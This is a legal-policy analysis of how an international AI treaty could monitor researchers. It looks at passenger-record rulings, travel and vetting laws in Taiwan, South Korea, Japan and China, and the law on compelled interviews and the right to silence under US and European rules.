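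A duty to report a new job abroad would be easier to defend than a ban because it would not stop anyone from leaving. But if reporting were burdensome enough to discourage moves, the CJEU could treat it as a restriction too.

### The draft treaty with Canada

Governments can often get people's travel records from airlines. A booking creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and traveling companions. Under a draft agreement signed in 2014, Canada would have received these records for everyone flying there from the EU and could have kept them for five years. The European Parliament asked the CJEU to examine the draft before it could take effect.

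In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form. But the court's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017) describes the systematic transfer, storage and use of all passengers' data as permissible "in essence."

The draft allowed transfers of sensitive data, such as facts about religion or health, without a good enough reason, and it described some kinds of data too vaguely. It also let Canadian officials use a visitor's records during the stay without prior approval from a court or independent body, keep them after the visitor had left even if nothing suggested any danger, and pass data to other countries that had not promised equivalent protection. Because of these problems, the EU and Canada had to negotiate again.

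This was the court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement complied with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017). The court ruled before the agreement bound anyone, whereas in *Kadi* it had acted years after the man's name went on a list. If the EU negotiated an AI treaty that required travel records, the Parliament or any member state could request the same kind of review. The limits on passing data to other countries would be a particular problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which provides for sharing everything with Washington and Beijing.

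### The EU's own passenger records

The EU has a similar system. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passenger records for flights into and out of the EU to a government unit in each member state. The unit checks them against police databases and against criteria meant to pick out suspicious travelers. Belgium's law extended the checks to flights, trains, buses and ferries within the EU, and the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged it.

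The CJEU upheld the EU Passenger Name Record Directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), but interpreted it so narrowly that the result was close to a new law. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, treats the judgment as a repair of the directive. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), the digital rights network EDRi expressed disappointment that the directive had survived at all.

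States may now use the records only against terrorism and serious crimes that have an objective link to air travel, though EU Reporter notes that an indirect link is enough. The directive let governments keep everyone's data for five years. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a summary by the politician Patrick Breyer, says that after the judgment they can generally keep it for only six months unless there is evidence that the passenger poses a risk.

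Flights within the EU have stronger protection. A state may collect data on all of them only during a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 105/22* (2022). At other times, it must limit collection to routes, travel patterns or airports that it has specific reasons to select.

The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. Staff might be unable to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the result hard for the passenger to challenge. Fixed criteria remain lawful if they do not discriminate, but an official must check every match before anyone acts on it.

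The directive lists the serious crimes for which governments may use this system, and AI research is not among them. Before a government could use the system to follow researchers for their work, the EU would have to make the banned research a serious crime and add it to the list. The link to air travel would then exist for a researcher who flew to a secret laboratory abroad to do that research, but not for one who did it in Munich. With or without this change, a government could not lawfully use the system to check whether law-abiding researchers had visited a possible new employer.

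### False alarms among 5,000 researchers

According to the 2022 judgment, at least five of every six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 were false matches when officials reviewed them. The European Commission's 2020 review of the directive reported that the checks flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019.

Suppose a treaty body ran similar checks on the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies. If each researcher made four return trips abroad by air every year, each flight created one record, and the checks flagged records at the 2019 rate, the system would process 40,000 records a year and flag 236. If five-sixths of those flags were wrong, there would be about 197 false alarms a year, or nearly four a week.

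The other 39 alarms would not all be genuine, because the five-in-six rate depends on how common wanted people are among ordinary passengers, and treaty violators would probably be much rarer among AI researchers. If five researchers a year flew abroad to do banned work and the checks flagged each of them once, the other 231 alarms would be false, about 46 for each real one.

At an hour each, one official would need only about six weeks to review all 236 alarms. The alarms would burden the researchers more than the official if the researchers missed flights or if their employers learned that an inspectorate had flagged them.

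A treaty body with a personnel declaration could avoid most of this guesswork by matching bookings with the names on its list. Many of the remaining errors would affect people who are not on the list, because a common name such as Wei Zhang or Daniel Kim would keep matching strangers' bookings, particularly those without a date of birth. Passport numbers would prevent most of these mistakes, but storing them would make a leak more harmful.

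A less intrusive rule would have researchers report their own trips, and only those on which they will work with a foreign AI developer. It would leave out holidays and family visits. American clearance holders have to report nearly all their private foreign travel, but they handle government secrets. Taiwan requires some technology staff to get travel permits, but these concern trips to China. A dishonest researcher could fail to report a trip, but inspectors who learned of it some other way would have a clear violation to ask about.

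### Phone location and the US Constitution

American law protects airline records much less than European law does. US border officials already receive passenger data for international flights, and no ruling like *Ligue des droits humains* limits their use of it to fighting terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel.

The U.S. Constitution gives some protection against continuous tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records because they reveal so much about a person's life. An agency that wanted to track AI researchers by phone would therefore normally need probable cause for each of them, which it would not have for people suspected of nothing.

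The Court did not extend its ruling to other business records that might incidentally reveal where someone has been. It also said it was not considering collection that involves foreign affairs or national security, and government lawyers defending an AI treaty would cite that limit.

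## Controls on private technology staff in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan intervene in the careers or travel of some people who work on sensitive technology for private companies. Taiwan requires some of them to get permission before visiting China. A South Korean company can have the government designate its key engineers, and in some cases the company can then find out when they left the country. Japan investigates company employees, with their consent, before letting them see certain government secrets. All three countries want to keep technology from leaking to foreign rivals. China worries about leaks to the United States, and in 2026 it began restricting travel by leading AI researchers at its private companies.

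### Taiwan's permits for trips to China

Taiwan has long required senior officials and people who handle state secrets to get approval before they visit mainland China. In May 2022 the legislature extended this rule to people who work on "national core critical technologies" with government money. The change took effect on April 28, 2023, according to Taiwan News, but the government did not publish its first list of technologies until that December. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*, count 22 items on the list, in fields such as defense, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security.

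Many people who work on a listed technology do not need a permit, because the regulation on state-funded projects, *國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, covers only projects for which the government paid more than half of the costs. A panel of at least five experts and officials reviews each project and hears from its leader. The organization doing the work then names the leader and everyone who can learn the technical secrets. The funding agency sends these names to the immigration authorities and tells each person that they are listed. The Immigration Agency's form for this register, the *建檔名冊*, has columns for identity number, job title, any foreign passport, the technology, and the dates on which the restriction starts and ends.

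The restriction lasts for the project and three years afterward. Article 9 of the Cross-Strait Act (*臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*) lets agencies extend the three years for former officials but not for people listed for their technology work. Whenever the government changes the list, funding agencies have three months to review their projects, including those whose funding ended less than three years earlier. An engineer who left a project two years ago could therefore learn that she needs a permit for the next year, even though the project's technology wasn't on the list when she left.

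Travelers must apply at least seven working days ahead, according to an official guide, *赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*, but officials can waive the deadline in an emergency. They need approval even to change planes in China. The application form (*進入大陸地區申請表*) asks where they will stay, whom they will visit and how to reach them by phone. Staff still on a project can apply to visit close relatives or attend exchanges related to their work, among other reasons. The funding agency gives its opinion, and a committee that includes the Interior Ministry and the National Security Bureau decides. Travelers must report to the funding agency afterward. Going without permission brings a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, which *Rules for travel to China updated* (Chung and Chin, 2023) puts at about US$65,000 to US$325,000.

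While the bill was still with the cabinet, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, argued that it covered too few people to stop the theft of trade secrets (Taipei Times, 2021). The group had a point, because an engineer on a company-funded chip project may know far more valuable secrets than a university researcher on the list, and she can fly to Shanghai without asking permission. But the funding condition also makes the rule easier to defend, because most people on the list accepted public money knowing the conditions.

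Taiwan's rule is also much milder than the Russian travel bans that the European Court of Human Rights rejected. It applies to one destination, officials consider each trip separately, and it ends on a known date. The European judges' main objection to the Russian bans still applies, because a listed engineer could send secrets to China by email. Taiwan's best answer is that Chinese officials can detain or threaten a visitor much more easily than someone in Taipei. Russia's similar argument failed because there was no individual assessment, which Taiwan's committee can make for each trip.

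### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea's law on strategic high-tech industries, the *Act on Special Measures* (2022), covers technologies that the industry minister has designated as strategic. The fields include chips, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robots and defense, according to Shin & Kim's *先端技術、国家核心技術及び戦略技術関連制度の比較* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the country's technology lists.

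A company that holds a strategic technology can ask the minister to designate the specialists who handle it. The minister decides after a committee chaired by the prime minister discusses the request. Under the *Enforcement Decree* (2022), the company must explain why it wants the designation and for how long, describe how it will prevent leaks, and supply each specialist's name, date of birth, career and education. Neither the Act nor the decree requires the specialist's consent. The rules can also cover foreign employees. JETRO (2023), Japan's trade promotion agency, commissioned a Korean law firm to analyze the case of a Japanese chip engineer who leaves a Korean company for a Japanese one.

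Designation allows the company to offer the specialist a contract that may forbid moving to a foreign company in the same business for a set period. Designation does not by itself stop anyone from changing jobs. The contract follows a standard form that the industry and employment ministers have agreed on, and it may also provide extra allowances and require the specialist to report a later job. The government must prepare measures to encourage specialists to stay in South Korea, and can pay part of the cost. A specialist can decline to sign, but the Act's article on specialists does not forbid the company from holding that against them.

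The employee's consent matters even less for travel records. A company may ask the industry minister for a designated specialist's entry and exit records if the specialist agrees. It may also ask without agreement in three situations:

- there is serious concern that a strategic technology will leak abroad;
- there is substantial reason to suspect that the specialist has broken the contract's terms on foreign competitors or confidentiality;
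- there is substantial reason to suspect that the specialist has stolen or leaked a strategic technology, or committed another act the law prohibits.

The industry minister then requests the records from the justice minister, who must hand them over unless there is a compelling reason not to. The article does not require court approval or notice to the specialist. "Serious concern" is a vague standard, and the company that invokes it may already be in a dispute with the specialist over a new job. A German employer would struggle to obtain such records under the GDPR. These terms come from the 2022 text, and parliament amended the Act again in December 2024 (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

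### Bans on joining a competitor

South Korean companies have used non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a rival after they leave. A researcher who had designed memory chips at SK Hynix signed a two-year non-compete clause, left in July 2022, and later joined the company's American rival Micron. In early 2024, when only about five months of the two years remained, a Seoul court ordered the researcher to stop working at Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of violation.

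The main objection to non-compete clauses is that they restrict freedom of occupation, which Article 15 of South Korea's constitution protects. In 2010 the country's Supreme Court refused to enforce one against a man who had left a company and set up a competing trading business. It told courts to weigh the employer's interest, the employee's former position, the length and scope of the restriction, any payment for it, the reason for leaving and the public interest. A minister's designation would help a company show that it had secrets worth protecting, but it should not excuse the company from keeping the restriction short or paying the employee for it.

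Kim Wan-gi (2026), in *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* ("The constitutional basis and limits of economic security laws"), points out that people carry technology in their heads, so restricting the movement of technology is closely tied to restricting the movement of people. Under Article 37 of South Korea's constitution, the state may restrict rights for national security only by statute and only as far as necessary, and it may never violate the essence of a right. Kim argues that private economic interests do not always have to give way to security. By that standard, a paid two-year ban on joining direct rivals would probably be upheld, while a lifelong ban on working abroad in one's own field would not.

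Taiwan's labor law caps non-competes at two years and requires the employer to pay the former employee at least half their salary for that time. German law does the same. California enforces almost no non-competes. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year.

An AI treaty that barred former researchers from certain jobs would raise the question of who compensates them. A company pays for a non-compete because it gains from delaying a rival's hire, but no company would gain this way from a treaty. If Germany barred 100 engineers from their occupation and paid each half of a €200,000 salary, it would spend €10 million a year. That is a small sum for a government, and a ban without pay would be much harder to defend as proportionate.

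### Japan's clearances for company employees

Japan's Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information took effect on May 16, 2025. It covers unpublished government information about essential infrastructure and supply chains whose leak could harm national security, such as plans for dealing with a cyberattack on the power grid. A ministry can share this information with a company under a contract, but only employees who have passed an investigation may see it. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and anyone who leaks the information, even after leaving the job, can go to prison for up to five years.

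Japan already had a 2013 secrecy law that mainly covered defense, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. When a government panel reviewed the system in 2023, about 130,000 people held clearances under that law. Of these, 97% were public employees and roughly 4,000 worked in private companies. The new law is meant to bring in more companies, partly so that they can join sensitive projects with allied countries.

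The government must tell employees what it will investigate and get their consent before it starts. It looks into seven subjects:

- links to espionage, terrorism or similar activity against essential infrastructure;
- criminal and disciplinary records;
- past mishandling of information;
- drug abuse;
- mental illness;
- drinking;
- debts and other finances.

Under the first of these, employees must also give the names, birth dates, addresses, and current and former nationalities of their close relatives and anyone they live with. The relatives' consent is not required. Investigators may question supervisors and acquaintances.

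The employer learns only whether the person passed, failed or refused. It may use that fact only to protect the information, and government guidelines from January 2025 list dismissal, pay cuts and demotion among the reprisals it must avoid. The law sets no criminal penalty for an employer that breaks this rule. An employee who fails is normally told why and can complain to the ministry that made the decision, but not to an independent body.

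The Japan Federation of Bar Associations opposed the plan in January 2024, before the bill reached parliament. It warned that the government could make too much information secret, that the investigations would intrude on privacy, and that employees would find it hard to refuse. The last criticism is strong even if every employer obeys the law. Suppose an engineer refuses because she does not want officials asking about her depression. Her company cannot demote her for refusing, but it has to keep her off the classified project, and her career will suffer if that project becomes the best route to promotion.

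The Japanese rule protects employees who refuse vetting better than American practice does, since American defense contractors' staff can lose their jobs if they refuse to cooperate. The Japanese protection works as long as the company has other work for the employee, which a small firm that does only classified contracts might not.

### China's travel rules for AI researchers

China has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these controls to private AI companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reported in May that some leading AI specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked top researchers to hand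 over their passports.

Bloomberg reported on September 28, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had extended the approval requirement to the families of some researchers and executives. *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?") (Huang, 2026) summarizes the report, saying that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. The report did not describe a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (Jeong, 2026) gives much the same account, but the two articles do not confirm each other because both rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

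These controls seem to be separate from China's published exit rules, which took effect on September 15. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a law firm's note to multinational companies, that the rules add grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving. One covers people who have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. That ground would not apply to a researcher's ten-year-old daughter, who has not violated export controls. Her family apparently needs permission because of instructions that officials gave privately, so a lawyer could not look up whom the instructions cover, how long they last or how to contest them.

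Going to court would probably help little anyway. Kim notes that China does not let citizens bring constitutional lawsuits against economic security measures, and that its constitution obliges them to protect the country's security and interests.

Taiwan also makes people who have done nothing wrong ask permission before they travel. But it publishes the conditions, tells people they are on the list, applies the rule to only one destination, sets an end date and does not restrict their families. A democracy that wanted travel permits for AI researchers would need at least these limits.

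China's controls could also weaken the kind of AI treaty that Baker and colleagues propose, which would rely on whistleblowers. A researcher in Hangzhou has a strong reason to keep quiet if their children need official permission to leave the country.

### The three laws applied to an AI researcher

The three democracies' laws differ most on consent and on who is covered.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
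|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Not required | Not required for designation; required for the contract; one of several grounds for releasing travel records | Required before the investigation |
| **Who is covered** | People who know the secrets of a listed technology, on projects the state mostly funds | Specialists in a strategic technology whom their company nominates | Employees who need to see designated government information |
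| **Duration** | The project and three years afterward | The period set in the designation and the contract | Up to ten years per clearance |
| **Compensation** | None | Possible allowances and state support | None |
| **Appeal** | Ordinary administrative appeals and courts | Ordinary courts | Complaint to the ministry that decided |

Suppose an engineer develops training methods for language models at a privately funded company. In Taiwan, she would need a permit to travel to China only if the state paid for most of her project and the technology was on the list.

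In South Korea, a company probably could not have a language-model researcher designated, because the fields Shin & Kim list do not include language models. It could nominate a colleague who designs memory chips for AI. In Japan, the researcher would need a clearance only if her work required secret government information, for example to protect a power company against attacks. She could refuse the clearance investigation and continue training models. The law does not let the government classify her employer's training methods.

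Taiwan's register is the closest of the three to the personnel declarations in the AI proposals, because it records names, job titles and technologies and includes people who have left. The government could extend it to AI research by adding techniques to the list, but only for mostly state-funded projects. To cover privately funded frontier AI companies, the legislature would have to remove the funding condition, and the government could then no longer argue that people on the register took public money and accepted the terms.

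South Korea's method would work badly for a treaty because it relies on companies to nominate their own staff. A chipmaker has good reason to name the engineers it fears losing, but a company running a forbidden AI project would leave out the people working on it.

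## Compelled interviews by inspectors and regulators

Inspectors could learn a lot from talking to staff, if the staff answer, because a company that leaves researchers off its list cannot easily hide them from their colleagues. In a compelled interview, a person who refuses to answer risks a legal penalty or the loss of their job. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors question employees of private plants. Regulators in the United States and Europe question company staff much more often, and most of the law on what a witness may refuse to answer comes from their cases.

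### The interview rule for chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention's Verification Annex allows OPCW inspectors to interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected country present. The inspectors may request only information they need for the inspection.

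The government may object that a question is irrelevant, but the rule does not give the employee or the company that right. If the head of the inspection team insists that the question is relevant, the team submits it to the government in writing for a reply, so officials may end up answering a question meant for a plant chemist. If the government refuses to allow an interview or an answer, the inspectors can note the refusal and any explanation in their confidential report.

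The rule creates duties only for governments. It doesn't require the chemist to say anything, and her rights to a lawyer, to stay silent and to keep her job depend on national law. This makes the rule easy for countries with very different constitutions to accept.

It also makes the interviews a poor way to catch a cheating government, because the chemist would have to accuse her government in front of its officials. Baker and colleagues would avoid this problem with private visits to a building that the inspecting side controls, whereas the November version of Article IX would let the home state oversee an interview.

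AI companies and inspectors would probably argue more about which questions are relevant than their counterparts in the chemical industry do. A chemist can say what a reactor produced last month while revealing little, but an engineer who explains the purpose of an experiment may reveal a valuable method. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same computers can train medical models and cyberweapons. They also note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An interviewer who could recognize a rehearsed answer about training methods could earn several times as much at the company.

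### Warrants and consent in the United States

Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Convention. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the site's owner or whoever is in charge for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason."

If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. Another country that suspects a violation can request a "challenge" inspection. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Willfully obstructing an authorized inspection is illegal. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security.

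Inspectors may not examine personnel data or research data unless the Convention requires it. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research would want these two kinds of data most.

The owner's consent also doesn't oblige the staff to answer questions. A warrant under the act describes the areas, documents and equipment that inspectors may examine, but does not order anyone to talk. If a chemist let the inspectors into her laboratory but declined to answer their questions, the government could try to argue that she had impeded the inspection. A subpoena, a formal order to testify, would be a more reliable way to compel her to answer.

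Some owners who refuse may have nothing to hide. Carnahan warned in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) that an owner opposed to arms control might refuse just to damage the treaty. One proposed solution was to make government contractors consent in advance, but the 1998 act forbids the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes as a condition of a contract or benefit. If Congress copied that provision for AI, the government could not use a company's Pentagon contract to make its staff give up their right to silence.

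### Henkin and Koplow on foreign inspectors

Louis Henkin, an American law professor, examined these questions 35 years before countries signed the Convention. In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), he imagined a disarmament treaty under which international inspectors would enter factories and question officials and private citizens. Stein (1961) reports in a review of the book, titled *Henkin*, that Henkin concluded the Constitution would allow most of this. The main exception was the home, where an inspection without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment.

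For interviews, Henkin proposed laws granting immunity to witnesses who would otherwise refuse to incriminate themselves. He also advised making the US government answerable to the international body and letting the government regulate its own citizens, to avoid the "new and difficult issues" that would arise if an international agency exercised power over Americans directly. He expected few Americans to meet an inspector, and thought arms control need not be more burdensome than the control of narcotics, liquor or firearms.

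His advice about national regulation still seems right, but the comparison doesn't fit a ban on AI research well, because inspectors would have to question many people about their ideas as well as their equipment. Other governments might also not trust a country to police its own researchers. The law review article *Individual Responsibility Under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* argues that a disarmament plan would probably need stronger guarantees than enforcement by national governments with "changing moods," and that outside authority over American citizens could raise substantial constitutional questions.

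*Arms Control Inspection* (Koplow 1988) concentrates on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Koplow argues that the United States could carry out many verification measures, but that some would require a warrant and others could not be done at all. He wanted negotiators to consider these limits before agreeing to inspections. For AI, his argument applies mainly to searches of offices and laptops, because asking someone a question is not a search. An engineer who does not want to answer has to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

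### Company lawyers at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses private nuclear plants and interviews their workers when it suspects safety violations. The NRC explained in a notice that nobody has to submit to an interview without a subpoena, and that there is no right to bring a lawyer to a voluntary one. The Administrative Procedure Act gives workers under subpoena a right to have a lawyer present.

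Plant owners often supplied the lawyers, some of whom told the NRC that they would report everything back to the company. The NRC found that workers hesitated to say anything damaging in front of these lawyers. In 1990 it adopted a rule that let its officials exclude a lawyer who represented "multiple interests" if they had a "reasonable basis" to believe that the lawyer's presence would impair the investigation.

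A federal appeals court struck this down the following year. In *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Ginsburg (1991) required "concrete evidence" that the lawyer would obstruct the inquiry, the standard the court had already set for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The NRC argued that it needed more power because a missed safety violation could have frightening consequences. Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, answered that the importance of an agency's mission does not reduce the right to a lawyer unless Congress expressly says so. The court let the NRC keep questioning witnesses separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Requirements Governing Exclusion of Counsel from Interviews Under Subpoena* reports that the agency later adopted the stricter standard.

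The case is named after a society of reactor operators, but the society did not qualify to bring it because it had not commented on the proposed rule. The utilities and engineering company that did qualify were defending their employees' right to choose a lawyer and their own chance to hear what the employees said.

An engineer at a frontier AI company would face the same problem if she accepted a free company lawyer and then wanted to report a secret project. A law implementing an AI treaty could pay for independent lawyers, which would preserve her choice and keep her employer out of the interview. The law should also explicitly extend the right to a lawyer to interviews by international inspectors. The Administrative Procedure Act covers people who must appear before a US agency or its representative, so it might not help someone whom foreign officials questioned without US officials present.

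### The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission

*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 26 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Earlier that month, the FTC had sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

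The FTC can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers, so it does not need a new AI law to compel interviews in such an investigation. It can summon anyone who may have relevant information, including a researcher, and the witness may bring a lawyer. If the witness refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order. A judge can therefore consider the witness's objections before any penalty for defying the order, a protection that Los Angeles hotels lacked in *Patel*.

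The FTC can compel interviews only for limited purposes. It could ask a safety researcher whether Anthropic's public claims about its safeguards were true, but it would have trouble justifying questions about a training method unconnected to consumers.

The European Commission has less power over individual researchers. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, and lets it test those models, including through their source code. Companies that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act does not expressly let the Commission interview a company's staff. If the Commission asks a French AI developer about a training run, the company can decide which employees help write the reply. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does let the Commission interview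 people who consent.

### What the right to silence covers

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. They can invoke it before a regulator as well as at a trial, even if they are innocent. It does not cover answers that would merely embarrass the witness, reveal a trade secret, or get a colleague or employer into trouble.

Companies have no right to silence. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. An engineer might therefore be able to refuse to explain an experiment but still have to produce the company's log of it.

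The government can also overcome the right against self-incrimination by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a witness must answer if prosecutors cannot use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against that witness. Prosecutors can still bring a case based on independent evidence. A witness who refuses to answer despite immunity can go to jail for contempt.

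Granting a witness immunity can make it much harder to prosecute them later. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified on television in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran after Congress granted him immunity. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year. An AI inspectorate that interviewed researchers under immunity and circulated the transcripts could make it similarly hard to prosecute any of them.

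### When the research itself is a crime

If an AI treaty caps the size of training runs and punishes only companies that exceed the cap, an engineer can usually describe her work to an inspector without risking prosecution. If the treaty instead requires countries to make some research a crime for individuals, an inspector who asks what she worked on in March may be asking her to confess to a crime.

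A researcher might worry about an interview even if she had broken no law. Under *Hoffman v. United States* (1951), a witness may refuse to give an answer that could supply one link in a chain of evidence against her. If officials had recently widened the definition of banned research, a careful lawyer would tell her to say nothing until she had immunity. The people who know most about a suspected project would have the most reason to keep quiet, so the criminal penalties would undermine the interviews meant to uncover violations.

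American lawyers noticed this conflict while countries were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft required governments to pass criminal laws and also to admit inspectors. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, proposed several solutions:

- deleting the requirement for criminal laws from the treaty;
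- limiting the crimes to the treaty's basic prohibitions, so that breaking an inspection rule would not be a crime;
- granting immunity to anyone forced to testify;
- keeping evidence from inspections out of later prosecutions.

The final Convention kept the requirement for criminal laws. An AI treaty could reasonably omit it if the treaty's main purpose is to find secret projects. Inspectors could offer researchers immunity for their answers, while companies and governments faced the penalties. Someone who had led a banned project might escape punishment by confessing, but the other countries would at least know about the project.

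A personnel declaration can raise the same self-incrimination objection as an interview. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the government could not force Communist Party members to register, because admitting membership could help prosecutors convict them. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law that required drivers involved in accidents to stop and give their names. Four of the five justices in the majority stressed that the law applied to the public at large and that having an accident is usually not a crime.

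A company's list of all its technical staff would be closer to *Byers*, since nearly everyone on it would be doing lawful work. Scher would have people at significant risk of doing banned research declare themselves, which is closer to *Albertson*. The form's wording would matter because giving a name and job title reveals much less than ticking a box for restricted techniques.

### Fear of prosecution abroad

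In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the Fifth Amendment does not protect a witness who fears prosecution only by a foreign country. The Justice Department suspected that Aloyzas Balsys, a Lithuanian immigrant living in New York, had taken part in Nazi persecution during the Second World War, and it subpoenaed him to testify about what he had done then. He refused to answer because he feared prosecution in Lithuania, Israel or Germany.

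The ruling would matter to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. American officials could give her immunity and order her to describe an experiment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a record of her answers could go to Beijing. American immunity does not bind a Chinese court, so her testimony could help convict her if she returned to China, or hurt her relatives there.

But Justice David Souter's majority opinion left room for an exception. He wrote that a witness might have a claim if the United States and its allies had passed similar laws against crimes of an international character, and if the American government were granting immunity to collect evidence for the other countries to use. An AI treaty that required common criminal laws and shared interview records would come close to meeting these conditions. The government might answer that it wanted the records for verification,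 not prosecution. That argument would be stronger if the treaty barred every member from using the interviews in criminal cases.

### The right to silence in Europe

European law protects the right to stay silent in some cases where the only penalty is a fine. Italy's securities regulator, Consob, questioned a man known in court records as DB about insider trading. He postponed the hearing several times, then appeared but refused to answer. Consob fined him €300,000 for insider trading and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate.

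In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the CJEU held that a regulator cannot punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish their liability for a crime or for an administrative offense with penalties severe enough to count as criminal. Italy's Constitutional Court then struck down the penalty for silence in such cases. An AI researcher who faced a large personal fine under a treaty law could make the same argument in a German or French court.

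The CJEU's ruling did not entitle DB to stay away from the hearing or use delaying tactics. A researcher would likewise have to attend the interview and could refuse only questions whose answers might incriminate her. She might have to tell inspectors what a colleague did, unless the answer would incriminate her too.

Companies have weaker protection against self-incrimination than individuals do. Under *Orkem* (1989), the European Commission can make a company supply facts and documents in a competition case even if they help to prove a violation, but it cannot force the company to admit one. A treaty inspectorate could therefore get much of its information from the employer's written answers, without making any employee choose between staying silent and admitting wrongdoing.

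The European Court of Human Rights focuses on how prosecutors use compelled answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then read his answers to a jury. The court ruled for Saunders because of how prosecutors used his answers, and did not condemn the questioning itself. A European government could probably require verification interviews if it kept the transcripts away from prosecutors.

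### Dismissal for refusing to answer

A researcher with a right to silence may still lose her job for using it. Most American employment is "at will," meaning the employer can end it for any reason the law does not forbid. The Fifth Amendment restricts the government, so a private AI company could generally fire an engineer who refused to answer inspectors, even if answering would have incriminated her.

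Public employees have more protection. In *Gardner v. Broderick* (1968), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not fire a policeman for refusing to give up his immunity from prosecution. It added that the city could have fired him for refusing to answer questions about his duties if it had let him keep that immunity.

Private employees can get similar protection when the government is responsible for the threat. In 2006 a federal judge in New York barred prosecutors from using statements by two people at the accounting firm KPMG, after finding that government pressure had led the firm to threaten to fire them or stop paying their legal fees unless they cooperated. If a treaty law required AI companies to dismiss anyone who refused an interview, courts would probably attribute the threat to the government. A company that made the threat on its own initiative would have a much stronger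 defense.

Some engineers will be more afraid of losing their jobs for answering. California protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or testify before a public body conducting an inquiry. An inspectorate in Geneva may not count as either, so a treaty law would need to protect these conversations explicitly.

In Germany, an employer with more than ten workers must normally justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for more than six months. It usually has to give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct. A regional labor court in Hamm held in 2009 that employees must answer their employer's questions about their own work even if the answers incriminate them. The ruling concerned questions from an employer, so the Munich company would have to show that it could order a researcher to answer the inspectorate.

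If inspectors demanded a researcher's dismissal, German courts would expect the company to defend her and try to change the inspectors' minds before dismissing her. Britain also requires a fair reason and a reasonable procedure, but employees normally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. That period is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

### Bringing a union representative

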